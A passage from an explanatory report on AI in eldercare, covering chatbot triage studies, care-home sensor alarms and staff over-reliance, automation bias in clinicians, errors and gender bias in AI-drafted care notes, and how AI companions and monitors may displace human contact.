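Newer models did better on the same cases, though how much better depended on how they were tested. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original wording and single-letter answers, the models under-triaged the asthma and diabetes emergencies in 17% of answers. The rate rose to 50% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's words and the models could reply in prose. It was 21% when the models read the patient's words but had to answer with a letter.

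All of the prose "misses" advised seeing a doctor the same day. A typical reply told the diabetic patient who gave only symptoms to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to take. Two of the models, acting as judges, had to convert that advice into a letter and chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a small sample of replies without seeing the judges' labels rated 20 of 23 as safe. The 50% therefore exaggerates the danger. The letter formats err in the other direction because they forbid the chatbot to ask the questions a nurse would ask.

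About 60% of the prose replies made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. A good telephone nurse does the same, but stays on the line for the answer. A chatbot's user has to find the meter, take the reading, remember what counts as high, and come back. She also has to call for help herself, unless someone has connected the chatbot to a service that can act. No patients took part in this test, so it did not measure how many would complete these steps. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important experiment still missing is a test with several turns, in which the chatbot can ask questions and the patient's replies follow a script.

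Chatbots also send people to the doctor needlessly. ChatGPT Health's advice was too urgent in 65% of the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered fine to watch at home. The figure was 95% when the message contained no test results or vital signs, and most messages from home would not include them. For a frail person, a wasted trip means a tiring day and a long wait among sick people. After a few such trips, she may dismiss "see a doctor" as something the chatbot always says.

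### When the person has memory loss

Memory loss makes it harder to get and follow health advice from an AI. A woman with dementia may not mention yesterday's fall because she has forgotten it, or may forget what the AI told her to do if she gets worse. She may also ask again an hour later in slightly different words and get different advice.

Developers already build protections for such users. Meng, Chen and colleagues (*Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, 2026) studied 45 people aged 60 and over with diagnosed cognitive impairment, who used AI health assistants, memory-training programs, health-management apps and companions. They interviewed 31 of them, all aged 60 to 77 with mild or moderate impairment, and relied on seven doctors and seven relatives for information about the other 14. They identified five kinds of protection, and people with mild impairment complained about each.

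| Protection | What the system does | What people with mild impairment disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advice | Offers possibilities, avoids a diagnosis, points to a doctor | Too little information for minor questions |
| Human approval | Requires a relative or clinician to confirm a decision | Losing decisions they could make themselves |
| Keeping the person thinking | Asks questions and gives hints before answering | Tiring, to the point of giving up |
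| Limits on the relationship | Ends long chats, suggests other people or activities | Other people are harder to reach |
| Warnings and controls | Announces recording and risks, lets relatives change settings | Warnings they could not understand |

Some of these protections address the failures in the Oxford-led transcripts. One man who had forgotten where he put his medicine found it after the app asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before. Similar questions could prompt him to mention a symptom he would otherwise leave out. Another man's system prompted him to show its answer to his daughter, who read it and decided what he should do, so she could have caught a bad answer. But a protection can also weaken the advice. One 65-year-old held back because of a notice that the system was recording, saying, "I don't dare to say everything."

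Older people lose autonomy most clearly when an app requires another person's approval. A 60-year-old with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder, and the app refused until a second person had scanned their face. Another man objected to having to consult his family on matters he could settle himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A system that applies the same checks to reminders and chest pain will annoy people, and they may stop using it before they have a serious symptom. It would make more sense to match the checks to the risk, letting people manage reminders freely but firmly directing them to a person for any new or severe symptom.

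Meng and colleagues argue that protections should also change with the degree of impairment. Tight limits gave people with severe impairment a needed safeguard, and one man with moderate impairment said limited information now suited him. Complaints largely disappeared among the most severely impaired, but they warn against taking this as success. Those people used the systems less, carers did more of the work for them, and some may no longer have been able to object. Most of the evidence about them came from their carers, who valued control and predictability. The interviews also can't show whether any protections prevented a harmful decision.

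Family approval assumes that family members are the right people to receive the information. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people aged 64 to 86 on low incomes who reported cognitive decline, each with someone who helped them. The older people chose which helper to trust with which task, and hid from their adult children how much help they were getting. Five of the ten brought a friend or neighbour to the study as their helper, and five of the ten helpers reported cognitive decline of their own. If an app automatically tells a son about his mother's falls or worrying questions, she may stop mentioning falls. Letting her name the contact while she can still choose, and occasionally checking that the contact can do the job, would avoid part of the problem.

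### When the alternative is no advice

Many people ask a chatbot because nobody else is available. A man who can't get a GP appointment for three weeks will otherwise rely on a web search or his own judgement. The Oxford-led experiment suggests that those are poor too, since its control group also chose the wrong response more often than not. The 2024 models were about as good as those alternatives for deciding what to do, but worse for working out what the illness might be. A current model that reliably tells people who describe stroke symptoms to go to hospital could be a real help to someone alone at night. People also ask chatbots questions they won't take to a doctor. According to Pew Research Center, 35% of users of all ages use them for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about.

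But few older users in the United States seem to be in that man's position. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked people who had used AI for health in the past year why. Only 6% of those aged 50 and over gave having no regular provider, or no appointment, as a major reason, compared with 38% of those under 30. Cost was a major reason for 12% of the older group and 29% of the younger. The gap is wide, though the samples are small and surveys easily miss the most isolated people. The pattern may also differ in countries with longer waits for a doctor.

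For an older person who has a doctor, the danger is that the chatbot's answer replaces a visit. Gallup found that 14% of adults of all ages who had recently used AI for health had skipped seeing a provider in the past 30 days because of the advice. It is unclear how many of those visits mattered. Skipping a visit for a cold saves everyone time, but skipping one for a new irregular heartbeat could lead to a stroke. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but it is unclear how many of the rest needed to.

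A trial could settle much of this if it recruited people over 65, some with mild memory impairment, and compared a current chatbot with a telephone nurse line and with whatever people do unaided. The nurse line matters because Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, judges that clinicians are still better at real-world triage in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, his commentary on the Oxford-led and ChatGPT Health studies. The trial should count emergencies that reached care too late, unnecessary visits, and the time from first symptom to the right kind of help.

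Emergencies are rare, which makes such a trial expensive. If one question in 200 concerned an emergency, and people missed a tenth of those, researchers would see one miss in every 2,000 questions. A cheaper study with written scenarios could come first. Older participants would speak to the chatbot as they would at home, and the researchers would phone the next morning to ask what it had advised and what they would have done. Either study should report results separately for people with and without ready access to a doctor, because the chatbot could help one group and harm the other, and an average would hide both effects.

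## How care staff come to depend on alarms, monitors and AI records

A care home resident may not know that the night carer walked past her door because the sensor under her mattress had not raised an alarm. Staff can rely on a monitor too much, by letting it replace their own checks, or too little, by ignoring its alarms, and both can happen on the same corridor. Researchers in care homes have recorded many ignored alarms and little over-reliance, but hardly anyone has tried to measure over-reliance there. The stronger evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments with doctors and medical students, and that evidence matters more now that AI also drafts the notes the next carer will read.

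### From a reliable monitor to an unchecked room

Suppose a home puts sensors under its residents' mattresses and they work well. For the first few weeks the night carers look in on everyone anyway, and each time they find what the screen at the desk already showed. Then, on a night when one resident is vomiting and a colleague is off sick, a carer skips the rooms where the screen shows someone asleep. Nothing goes wrong, and she saves half an hour. She does it again on the next busy night, and after a few months she does it on calm nights too. A new colleague who learns the job from her never learns to check every room.

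If a bed rolls over its sensor's cable at night and damages the cable, staff at the desk can't tell the dead sensor from a sleeping resident unless the system reports its own faults. If the fault goes unnoticed and the resident falls, no alarm sounds, and because no one is scheduled to check on her, she isn't found until the day shift.

Skipping a check saves time immediately, while any resulting harm comes rarely, late and often on someone else's shift. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. All three conditions often hold at five in the morning in a care home. *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* (Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues, 2017) describes one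 home where the minimum night staffing was two care workers for 27 beds. The 2019 paper adds that people reportedly defer to a machine most when it classes a case as normal, and a silent monitor in effect does this all night.

False alarms make staff rely on alarms less. A carer who hurries to room 14 four times in a week and finds only a resident turning over will walk to the fifth alarm, and will finish what she is doing before the sixth. This is called alarm fatigue, though much of it is simply learning from experience. She can ignore the alarm in room 14 and, on the same night, skip checking room 9 because its sensor never goes off.

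### A year of alarms in a thirty-bed home

A hypothetical care home shows how the two faults combine. All 30 residents have bed sensors, and each resident has a 1 in 200 chance of an emergency on any given night. The sensors detect 95% of emergencies, but each sensor also raises a false alarm on 10% of the nights when nothing is wrong with its resident.

A home with 30 residents has 10,950 resident-nights a year, and about 55 of them bring an emergency. The sensors detect 52 of these emergencies and miss three. On the other resident-nights, they raise about 1,090 false alarms. Staff therefore get around three alarms a night, and one alarm in 22 is real. The home has one real alarm a week, so a carer who works half the nights may well go two weeks without responding to one.

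How much harm the three missed emergencies do depends on whether carers still make rounds. Suppose the night lasts nine hours and an emergency is equally likely at any moment. If a carer looks into every room every two hours, a resident whose sensor failed waits about an hour on average and two at most. Without rounds, she waits four and a half hours on average and possibly nine. The last row of the table assumes that staff are also so tired of false alarms that they ignore one alarm in ten, whether or not it is real. This leaves another five emergencies without help, compared with the three that the sensors miss.

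| | Emergencies a year with no prompt response | Total waiting, with two-hourly rounds | Total waiting, no rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensors | 55 | 55 hours | 246 hours |
| Sensors, staff answer every alarm | 3 | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Sensors, staff ignore one alarm in ten | 8 | 8 hours | 36 hours |

Over a year, residents wait a total of 12 hours with sensors alone, or 36 if staff ignore some alarms, compared with 55 with rounds alone. A manager could reasonably read these figures as an argument for dropping the rounds.

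But without rounds, a few people do all the remaining waiting, and they may get no help all night. If the emergency were a stroke, half of them would wait too long to get clot-dissolving drugs. With rounds, nobody waits more than two hours. The table also treats misses as independent, but a sensor with a broken cable stays broken until somebody notices, and a carer who never enters the room is unlikely to notice. Carers on rounds also find problems that a bed sensor can't detect, such as a wet sheet or a water glass out of reach.

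### What researchers have seen in care homes

Hall and colleagues spent 175 hours observing three dementia care homes in north-west England in 2014. The homes used bed sensors or pressure mats on the floor beside the bed, and in all three, staff often seemed not to respond to alarms. Staff later explained that they knew whose alarm was likely to go off and what it probably meant. If a resident was out of her room, one nurse said, "you wouldn't bother looking". This local knowledge saved staff many unnecessary trips, but it is reliable only while residents keep to their usual patterns.

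The homes sent every alarm throughout the building so that all staff would know of a possible incident, and managers acknowledged that this risked complacency. Each person who hears an alarm can assume that somebody else is going. Some staff avoided carrying a pager by not replacing its batteries or claiming it was broken. At one home, staff disagreed about which residents had bed sensors, so a carer could have been relying on a sensor that didn't exist.

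*Social practices of nurse care coordination using sensor technologies* (Jahnke, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) reports a more basic failure at an assisted-living facility in the American Midwest. University engineers had spent 15 years developing its alert system with the nurses. Then a private company took over the clinical staff, and most of the people who had helped design the system left. The new work phones received alerts only by email, and staff who were on their feet all shift had no time to scroll through an inbox. The health alerts also went to special tablets, but the nursing staff either did not know about them or did not find them useful. The developers learned that nobody was playing the short video clips that show whether a fall is real.

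All five staff members whom Jahnke and colleagues interviewed complained of false fall alerts, which pets and thrown blankets set off. One said that "nine out of ten times they are not real". Another thought eight in ten falls happened in the bathroom, out of the sensors' view. These figures are impressions. The system sent only four or five fall alerts a day across the 33 residents with active sensors, which is a small number to cause fatigue, but it may have been enough because staff had to find an email for each one. The staff also valued the system, which they said had helped them catch urinary infections early and reach some residents soon after a fall.

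Calls for help can go unanswered even when nearly all of them are genuine. Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, timed 201 calls in a New York State nursing home where residents press a button to call staff. Staff took longer than the five-minute target half the time. They cancelled 20 of the calls without helping straight away because they were too busy, and sometimes forgot to come back. Ali and Li chose this home partly because of its many complaints about slow responses, so it is probably worse than most. But residents had pressed the button themselves, so false alarms can't explain the delays, and a more accurate sensor would not have helped much.

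In Dutch fieldwork at a nursing home for people with dementia and a facility for people with intellectual disabilities, staff kept doing their rounds despite the surveillance devices, and some turned the devices off because of alarm fatigue. Foley, an editor at the *American Journal of Nursing*, which published the study, reported its conclusion that the technology was unlikely to weaken the relationship between carers and residents. *Safety first?* (Niemeijer, 2020), a talk by the study's lead researcher, quotes a staff member who called the work "still human labor" and pointed out that the technology can't show whether a bedrail is still up.

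In *Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (2026), Chang and Wang followed two homes for six months as they introduced a sensor system with AI risk scores. One carer, who had heard the system never gave false alarms, tested its fall detection by dropping a weighted pillow from different heights. When false alarms were frequent, a young carer and her colleague split manual room checks and logging between them. They kept doing this after the system had run well for two weeks because, she said, "we couldn't just trust it."

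Two weeks is too short for complacency to set in. The carers had also just seen the system fail repeatedly, and a researcher was watching them. Researchers would do better to look for complacency a year or two later, when most staff have never seen the system fail. Junior staff also did more of the extra checks, and they are presumably the first to drop them when a colleague is away.

None of these studies measures complacency. To do that, researchers would have to count how often staff look into rooms before a monitor arrives and again a year later, or disable a sensor in a safe test and time how long staff take to notice. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of alarms that sound when someone at risk of falling starts to get up, only 11 of them set in aged care. Some homes had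 stopped using the alarms, partly out of concern that staff were waiting for the alarm instead of learning what each resident needed. These reported reasons are the closest thing to direct evidence of complacency in eldercare.

### Whether the alarms prevent falls

Families often believe that alarms almost guarantee that residents won't fall, according to Stephen and colleagues. In the English homes, care records contained repeated statements that staff had put down pressure mats "to ensure" residents did not fall, though most staff knew the mats could not guarantee this.

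The trials of bed alarms are from hospitals, and their results are discouraging. Researchers randomised 16 nursing units in an American city hospital, with 27,672 patients, to receive either training and support for using bed alarms or only access to them. Alarm use rose to 64 days per 1,000 patient-days in the units with support, against about two in the comparison units, but falls did not decrease. The estimated fall rate was 9% higher with the support, with a confidence interval from 15% lower to 53% higher.

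*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite change. Over ten months, 18 hospital wards in Melbourne moved at random times from their usual alarm use to either very little or none. The hospitals had agreed beforehand that alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days, on wards that had about ten. Reducing alarm use to very little passed this test narrowly, as the data could just rule out an increase of two falls. For wards told to stop using alarms, the best estimate was 0.9 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, and the data could not rule out an increase of more than three. Many wards also missed their targets for reducing alarm use, so the trial compared fewer alarms with somewhat more.

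Staff and families are wrong to rely on alarms to prevent falls, largely because help often arrives too late. Pu and colleagues cite observations that 52% of alarms were false and that a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. An unsteady person can stand up and fall in a few seconds. Hospital staff told researchers that they needed alarms because they were short of people, but also that the alarms failed because too few people were free to respond. An alarm can still shorten the time someone spends on the floor, which is a good reason to have one.

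Most of these alarms were simple pressure pads. Better sensors, including ones that use AI to tell a fall from a blanket, should cause fewer false alarms, and carers will then have more reason to assume a resident is safe when no alarm sounds. In a home that replaces its pads, carers may therefore ignore fewer alarms but also check rooms less often.

### Experiments with doctors and students

Medicine has much better evidence than eldercare on whether people check a machine's work, though the people studied do different jobs from care staff. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled the available experiments and estimated that wrong advice from a clinical decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

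*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment most like a silent bed sensor. In it, 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed for invented patients. The software gave correct alerts for some patients, had no alerts for others, and had alerts that failed for the rest. In simple cases, correct alerts cut the share of students who missed an error by 38 percentage points compared with no alerts, while an alert system that stayed silent about an error raised it by 33 points, presumably because students took the silence to mean that the prescription was safe. About two-thirds also accepted a false alert.

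Interruptions and harder cases did not affect these errors, which counts against the idea that people stop checking mainly because they are busy. However, care staff on a night shift who skip a check because they are needed in another room face time pressure that the students in the laboratory didn't.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few products in use would be wrong 30% of the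 time, and readers might well grow warier of one that was.

Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation bias in large language model assisted diagnostic reasoning among AI-trained physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors with sound advice. The trial was small, and real advice is wrong in far fewer than half of cases. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but each might be harder to catch because doctors would have less reason to expect it.

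It is hard to say whether care workers would do better or worse than radiologists. They have less medical training, and a care assistant may feel less free to overrule a system that her manager bought. But she saw the resident yesterday and the day before and, if she has time, can go and look at her again, whereas a radiologist in an experiment has only the image.

### Whether staff lose the skill

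Deskilling would show up when people work without the machine, whereas complacency and bias affect what they do while it is helping them. The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

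The drop is large, and each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively without it. But the study did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, which suggests something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures, but it is long enough to change how actively doctors search, and the old habit might return quickly.

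No one has run a comparable study in eldercare. The skill most at risk there is probably noticing that a resident isn't herself today, from how she holds her cup or how long she takes to answer. Carers learn this by spending time with residents and seeing what happens next. A carer trained in a home where a screen flags changes in residents each morning may never have learned it, which would be harder to fix than an experienced carer being out of practice. Homes that want to keep the skill will have to practise working without the system, as they would for a power cut.

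### Care notes that a machine drafts

A draft from an AI note-taker such as Magic Notes can include something nobody said, leave out something important, attribute a daughter's worry to her mother, or turn "I sometimes manage the stairs" into "manages stairs". For *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2026), a British research organisation, interviewed social workers who used such tools. One described a summary that recorded suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any.

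The best counts of such errors come from general medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked nearly 13,000 sentences in 450 AI-written consultation notes. They found that about 1.5% of the sentences contained something the conversation did not support, and they rated 44% of these errors as major. On average, that is about two unsupported sentences for every five notes, one of them major. Newer models may well do better.

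At that rate, a social worker who reads five drafts carefully will find nothing seriously wrong in most of them. The drafts are fluent and the visit is fresh in her mind, so she can easily miss places where the text differs from what she remembers. Checking is also tedious, and by the third month she skims. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some workers spent up to an hour checking a transcript and others only a few minutes, but nobody seems to have followed the same workers to see whether they check less over time. The experiments with silent alerts suggest that they would, and that they would miss omissions first, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

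Managers can speed up this dependence without meaning to. If a tool saves a worker 30 minutes per visit and careful checking takes 15, the real saving is 15 minutes. An organisation that books extra visits based on the full 30 leaves no time for checking, even if its policy makes workers responsible for their notes. Uncorrected errors then reach the next worker to visit. If software later summarises the whole file, the errors can also reach readers who have no recording to compare it with.

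Even a careful reader can't catch every fault in AI records, because some show up only across many of them. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took real case notes on 617 people receiving adult social care in London and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. He had several language models summarise both versions and compared almost 30,000 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often about men. From notes that differed only in gender, it described an 84-year-old Mr Smith as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and Mrs Smith as independent despite her limitations.

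Councils decide how much care to offer partly on the basis of such descriptions, so women could receive less. Rickman did not test whether this happens, and a worker who knows the person might correct for it. But a worker checking Mrs Smith's summary would find little that is false, and would not have the version about Mr Smith to compare it with. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so the choice of model matters, and a council can run Rickman's test before it buys and again whenever the supplier changes the model. The models he tested date from 2024, and his results are weak evidence about the ones suppliers use today.

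Care homes can also treat monitoring data as records of care. One of the English homes fitted sensors that logged each time a bedroom door opened, as a record of night checks. Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, report doubts about how far such data count as evidence of proper care. The log shows only that the door opened. In the Chinese homes, a carer objected to letting a computer influence whether a resident got fewer visits, and her team agreed to keep the system's recommendations out of the care logs.

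### What keeps people checking

Training is the usual remedy, but it is probably a weak one by itself. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of training, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Staff can also learn how to operate an alarm without learning when to distrust it. Hall and colleagues found that training on the bed sensors was mostly informal, and that a manual for one location-tracking system encouraged staff to start using it on the grounds that "you cannot do any harm". Care staff would learn more from facts about their own building, such as which rooms have sensors, which spots the sensors don't cover, how many falls the sensors missed last year, and which phone receives the alerts.

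An explanation of why the system flagged someone could help a carer judge the alert, but it can also make a wrong alert more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations with members of the public on reading and reasoning tasks and found that they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an alarm fails to go off, carers get no explanation to check.

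European law addresses over-reliance largely through awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and can disregard the output or stop the system. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. For AI built into products that already need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A bed sensor sold as an ordinary nurse-call accessory, or a tool that only drafts notes for a worker to correct, may fall outside both groups. Awareness also doesn't give a carer who is alone at night with thirty residents the time to check the output.

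Making people think before they see the AI's answer works better than showing them the answer and an explanation straight away, at least in the laboratory. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), volunteers who had to make their own decision first or wait for the AI's suggestion followed wrong suggestions less often, but they also liked these designs least. In care, a social worker could write down the three most important things from a visit before opening the AI draft, which takes a couple of minutes and gives her something to compare the draft with. Night staff could check a few rooms at set times, whatever the screen shows. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026) similarly recommends regular audits and independent second checks for high-risk decisions, but did not test them. Checks can also become a formality, and a log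 of door openings would not reveal this.

Reducing false alarms helps with the opposite fault, staff ignoring alarms. Suppose the invented thirty-bed home makes its sensors less sensitive, so that false alarms halve and detection falls from 95% to 90%. The sensors now miss five or six emergencies a year instead of three. If staff then ignore half as large a share of alarms, about eight emergencies a year still go without a prompt response, the same as before, but staff make about 460 fewer wasted trips. That staff would respond better is a guess, which a home could test by trying the change for a few months. Adjusting the settings for each resident can do more than using the same setting for everybody. In one of the Chinese homes, a carer spent two nights adjusting the pressure mats of a resident with Parkinson's disease, whose tremors had been setting off constant alarms, and expected to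 redo the work if the resident's medication changed.

Planted tests are the most direct remedy for the lack of feedback. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners regularly have something to find. In the thirty-bed home, the sensors miss three emergencies a year, too few for anyone to learn from. A manager who unplugged the sensor in an empty room once a week and recorded how long staff took to report it would have 52 results a year. An agency could add a false sentence to one in fifty draft notes and remove it before the note reached the record, whether or not the worker caught it.

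No one appears to have tested eldercare staff with planted errors, and doing so could easily go wrong. The home with the door sensors seems at first not to have told its night staff what the sensors were for, and mistrust lingered after managers explained. Staff who think a planted error is a trap will watch for more traps or look for another job. Managers should therefore announce the tests in advance and report results for the team as a whole. If staff keep missing the errors, managers should first check the rota and the sensors. If a team catches only half the planted errors, for example, the agency can't rely on workers' checks alone, and it could have a second person listen to a sample of the recordings.

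## How AI contact displaces visits, calls and staff hours

Displacement is a fall in human contact or care caused by introducing a machine. For example, if carers stop checking rooms because the sensors raise no alerts, their employer may remove those checks from the rota, leaving nobody scheduled to look in. An older person may also spend time with a machine that she would have spent with people, and her family may ring or visit less because she already seems to be monitored.

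Researchers know most about the effects on staff and least about the effects on families. Japanese nursing homes that bought robots did not end up with fewer employees, though they may have provided fewer hours of care. In three Swedish municipalities that officials studied, night cameras replaced visits, and staff mostly used the time saved for other work.

### Time with the machine instead of people

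An AI companion reduces human contact if talking to it eases loneliness that would have led someone to call a friend, but not if it only replaces television, as it probably did for many of Sandra Cota's hours with ElliQ. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record how often people see and phone others, with and without an AI companion, for long enough for habits to change. The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, a robot with human-written replies, found no change in contact with friends and relatives, but it was too small to detect the loss of one call a week.

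*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). They did not select participants by age, and the average age was 40.

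People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the four weeks, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so other circumstances could explain the pattern. For example, someone whose friends were away for a fortnight would have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. The researchers did assign the type of chatbot, but this changed average use by less than two minutes a day.

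Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. That seems too little to displace much socialising, so the link between longer use and less socialising probably arises at least partly because people who socialise less use the chatbot for longer.

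An older person who lives alone can talk to a companion for years, far longer than the trial lasted, so the trial can't show that companions are harmless to her social life either. Some of its exploratory results are a reason to study the question further. Older participants tended to be more dependent on the chatbot at the end, although few of them can have been over 65. Among people who socialised little at the start, those assigned to discuss personal matters ended up socialising slightly less than those who could talk about anything. The researchers made so many such comparisons that a few would look significant by chance. Still, a companion for lonely older people does much the same thing, talking about personal matters with someone who sees few people.

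### When the family rings less

Suppose a woman rings her father every evening to find out whether he has eaten and taken his tablets. The call also gives him company. When an app starts sending her updates on his meals and tablets, she no longer needs to ring, and on busy evenings she doesn't, so they speak less without her having decided to. The app could also have the opposite effect, if it alerts her to a bad day she would have missed, or if it leaves them free to talk about nicer things, as Gary Lovelace hoped his check-in call would do for him and his mother.

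Isaiah's son takes comfort from seeing on the app that his father talks to Alexa often, but this can mislead him. A man with nobody else to talk to may well talk to a speaker more, so the app could look most reassuring in the weeks when he is loneliest.

Evidence on families comes mostly from individual cases, and some of it suggests that machines can leave relatives with more to do. *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a case study by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), covers three municipalities that use night cameras and automatic medicine dispensers in place of some home visits. Some relatives worried more once the visits stopped. Some took on more responsibility, for instance by telling staff when the person's needs had changed, which a visiting carer might have noticed. Others, who lived with the person, liked having fewer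 strangers in the house at night.

An older person's total contact could therefore stay the same while the work moves from a paid carer to a daughter. To detect this, a study would have to count family calls and staff visits separately. Researchers could count the family calls fairly cheaply from phone records. They could give half of the families, chosen at random, a monitoring app straight away and the other half the app three months later. If families ring five times a week on average, with a standard deviation of three calls, the study would need about 140 families in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of one call a week. That is almost four times as many people as the Tokyo trial had, but the study would need no robots and no operators working in shifts.

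### Robots and staff in Japanese nursing homes

To show that a machine has reduced the care people receive, researchers need staff hours per resident before and after it arrived, and the same figures for similar homes without it. The closest evidence is from Japan, where some prefectures (regional governments) have subsidized care robots since 2015. These "robots" include lifting aids and talking devices, but the most common are monitors that detect whether a resident has got out of bed or fallen.

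Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017, when 26% had some kind of robot. Homes with robots had about 4% more care workers than comparable homes without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison may also mislead, because a home might buy robots because it can't find staff.

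To get round this, the researchers used differences in how many robots per nursing home each prefecture planned to subsidise. They argue that the reasons for these differences had little to do with how well staffed the homes were. Homes were more likely to have robots in prefectures that planned to subsidise more of them. If the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots, any extra staff in those prefectures must have been caused by the robots. Using this method, the researchers estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%.

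The large gap between 4% and 28% is a reason for caution. Eggleston and colleagues think the lower figure understates the true effect, because understaffed homes buy robots. Generous prefectures may also have helped their nursing homes in other ways the study did not capture. But neither figure suggests that robots reduced the number of people employed.

All the extra staff were on flexible contracts, which are often part-time. The number of care workers on these contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The number in regular jobs fell by an estimated 8%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a sixth. The survey did not ask about hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that care hours per resident may have gone up or down. For example, twelve new part-timers working ten hours a week each would only replace the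 hours lost when three people on 40-hour weeks leave.

Later surveys of Japanese homes, in 2020 and 2022, broadly agree with this. According to the researchers' summary, published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and homes that doubled that number tended to gain 3% more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. As homes acquired more robots, staff left less often, and residents had fewer bed sores and spent less time in restraints. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), an account of the same research by ITIF, another think tank, adds that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3%. These are all associations, and a well-run home may both buy monitors and keep its staff.

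The evidence on turnover is mixed. In the 2017 survey, 14.3% of care workers had left homes with robots and 15.6% had left homes without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues, using the subsidy method, found that robots made managers much less likely to call retention a problem, though that estimate is imprecise.

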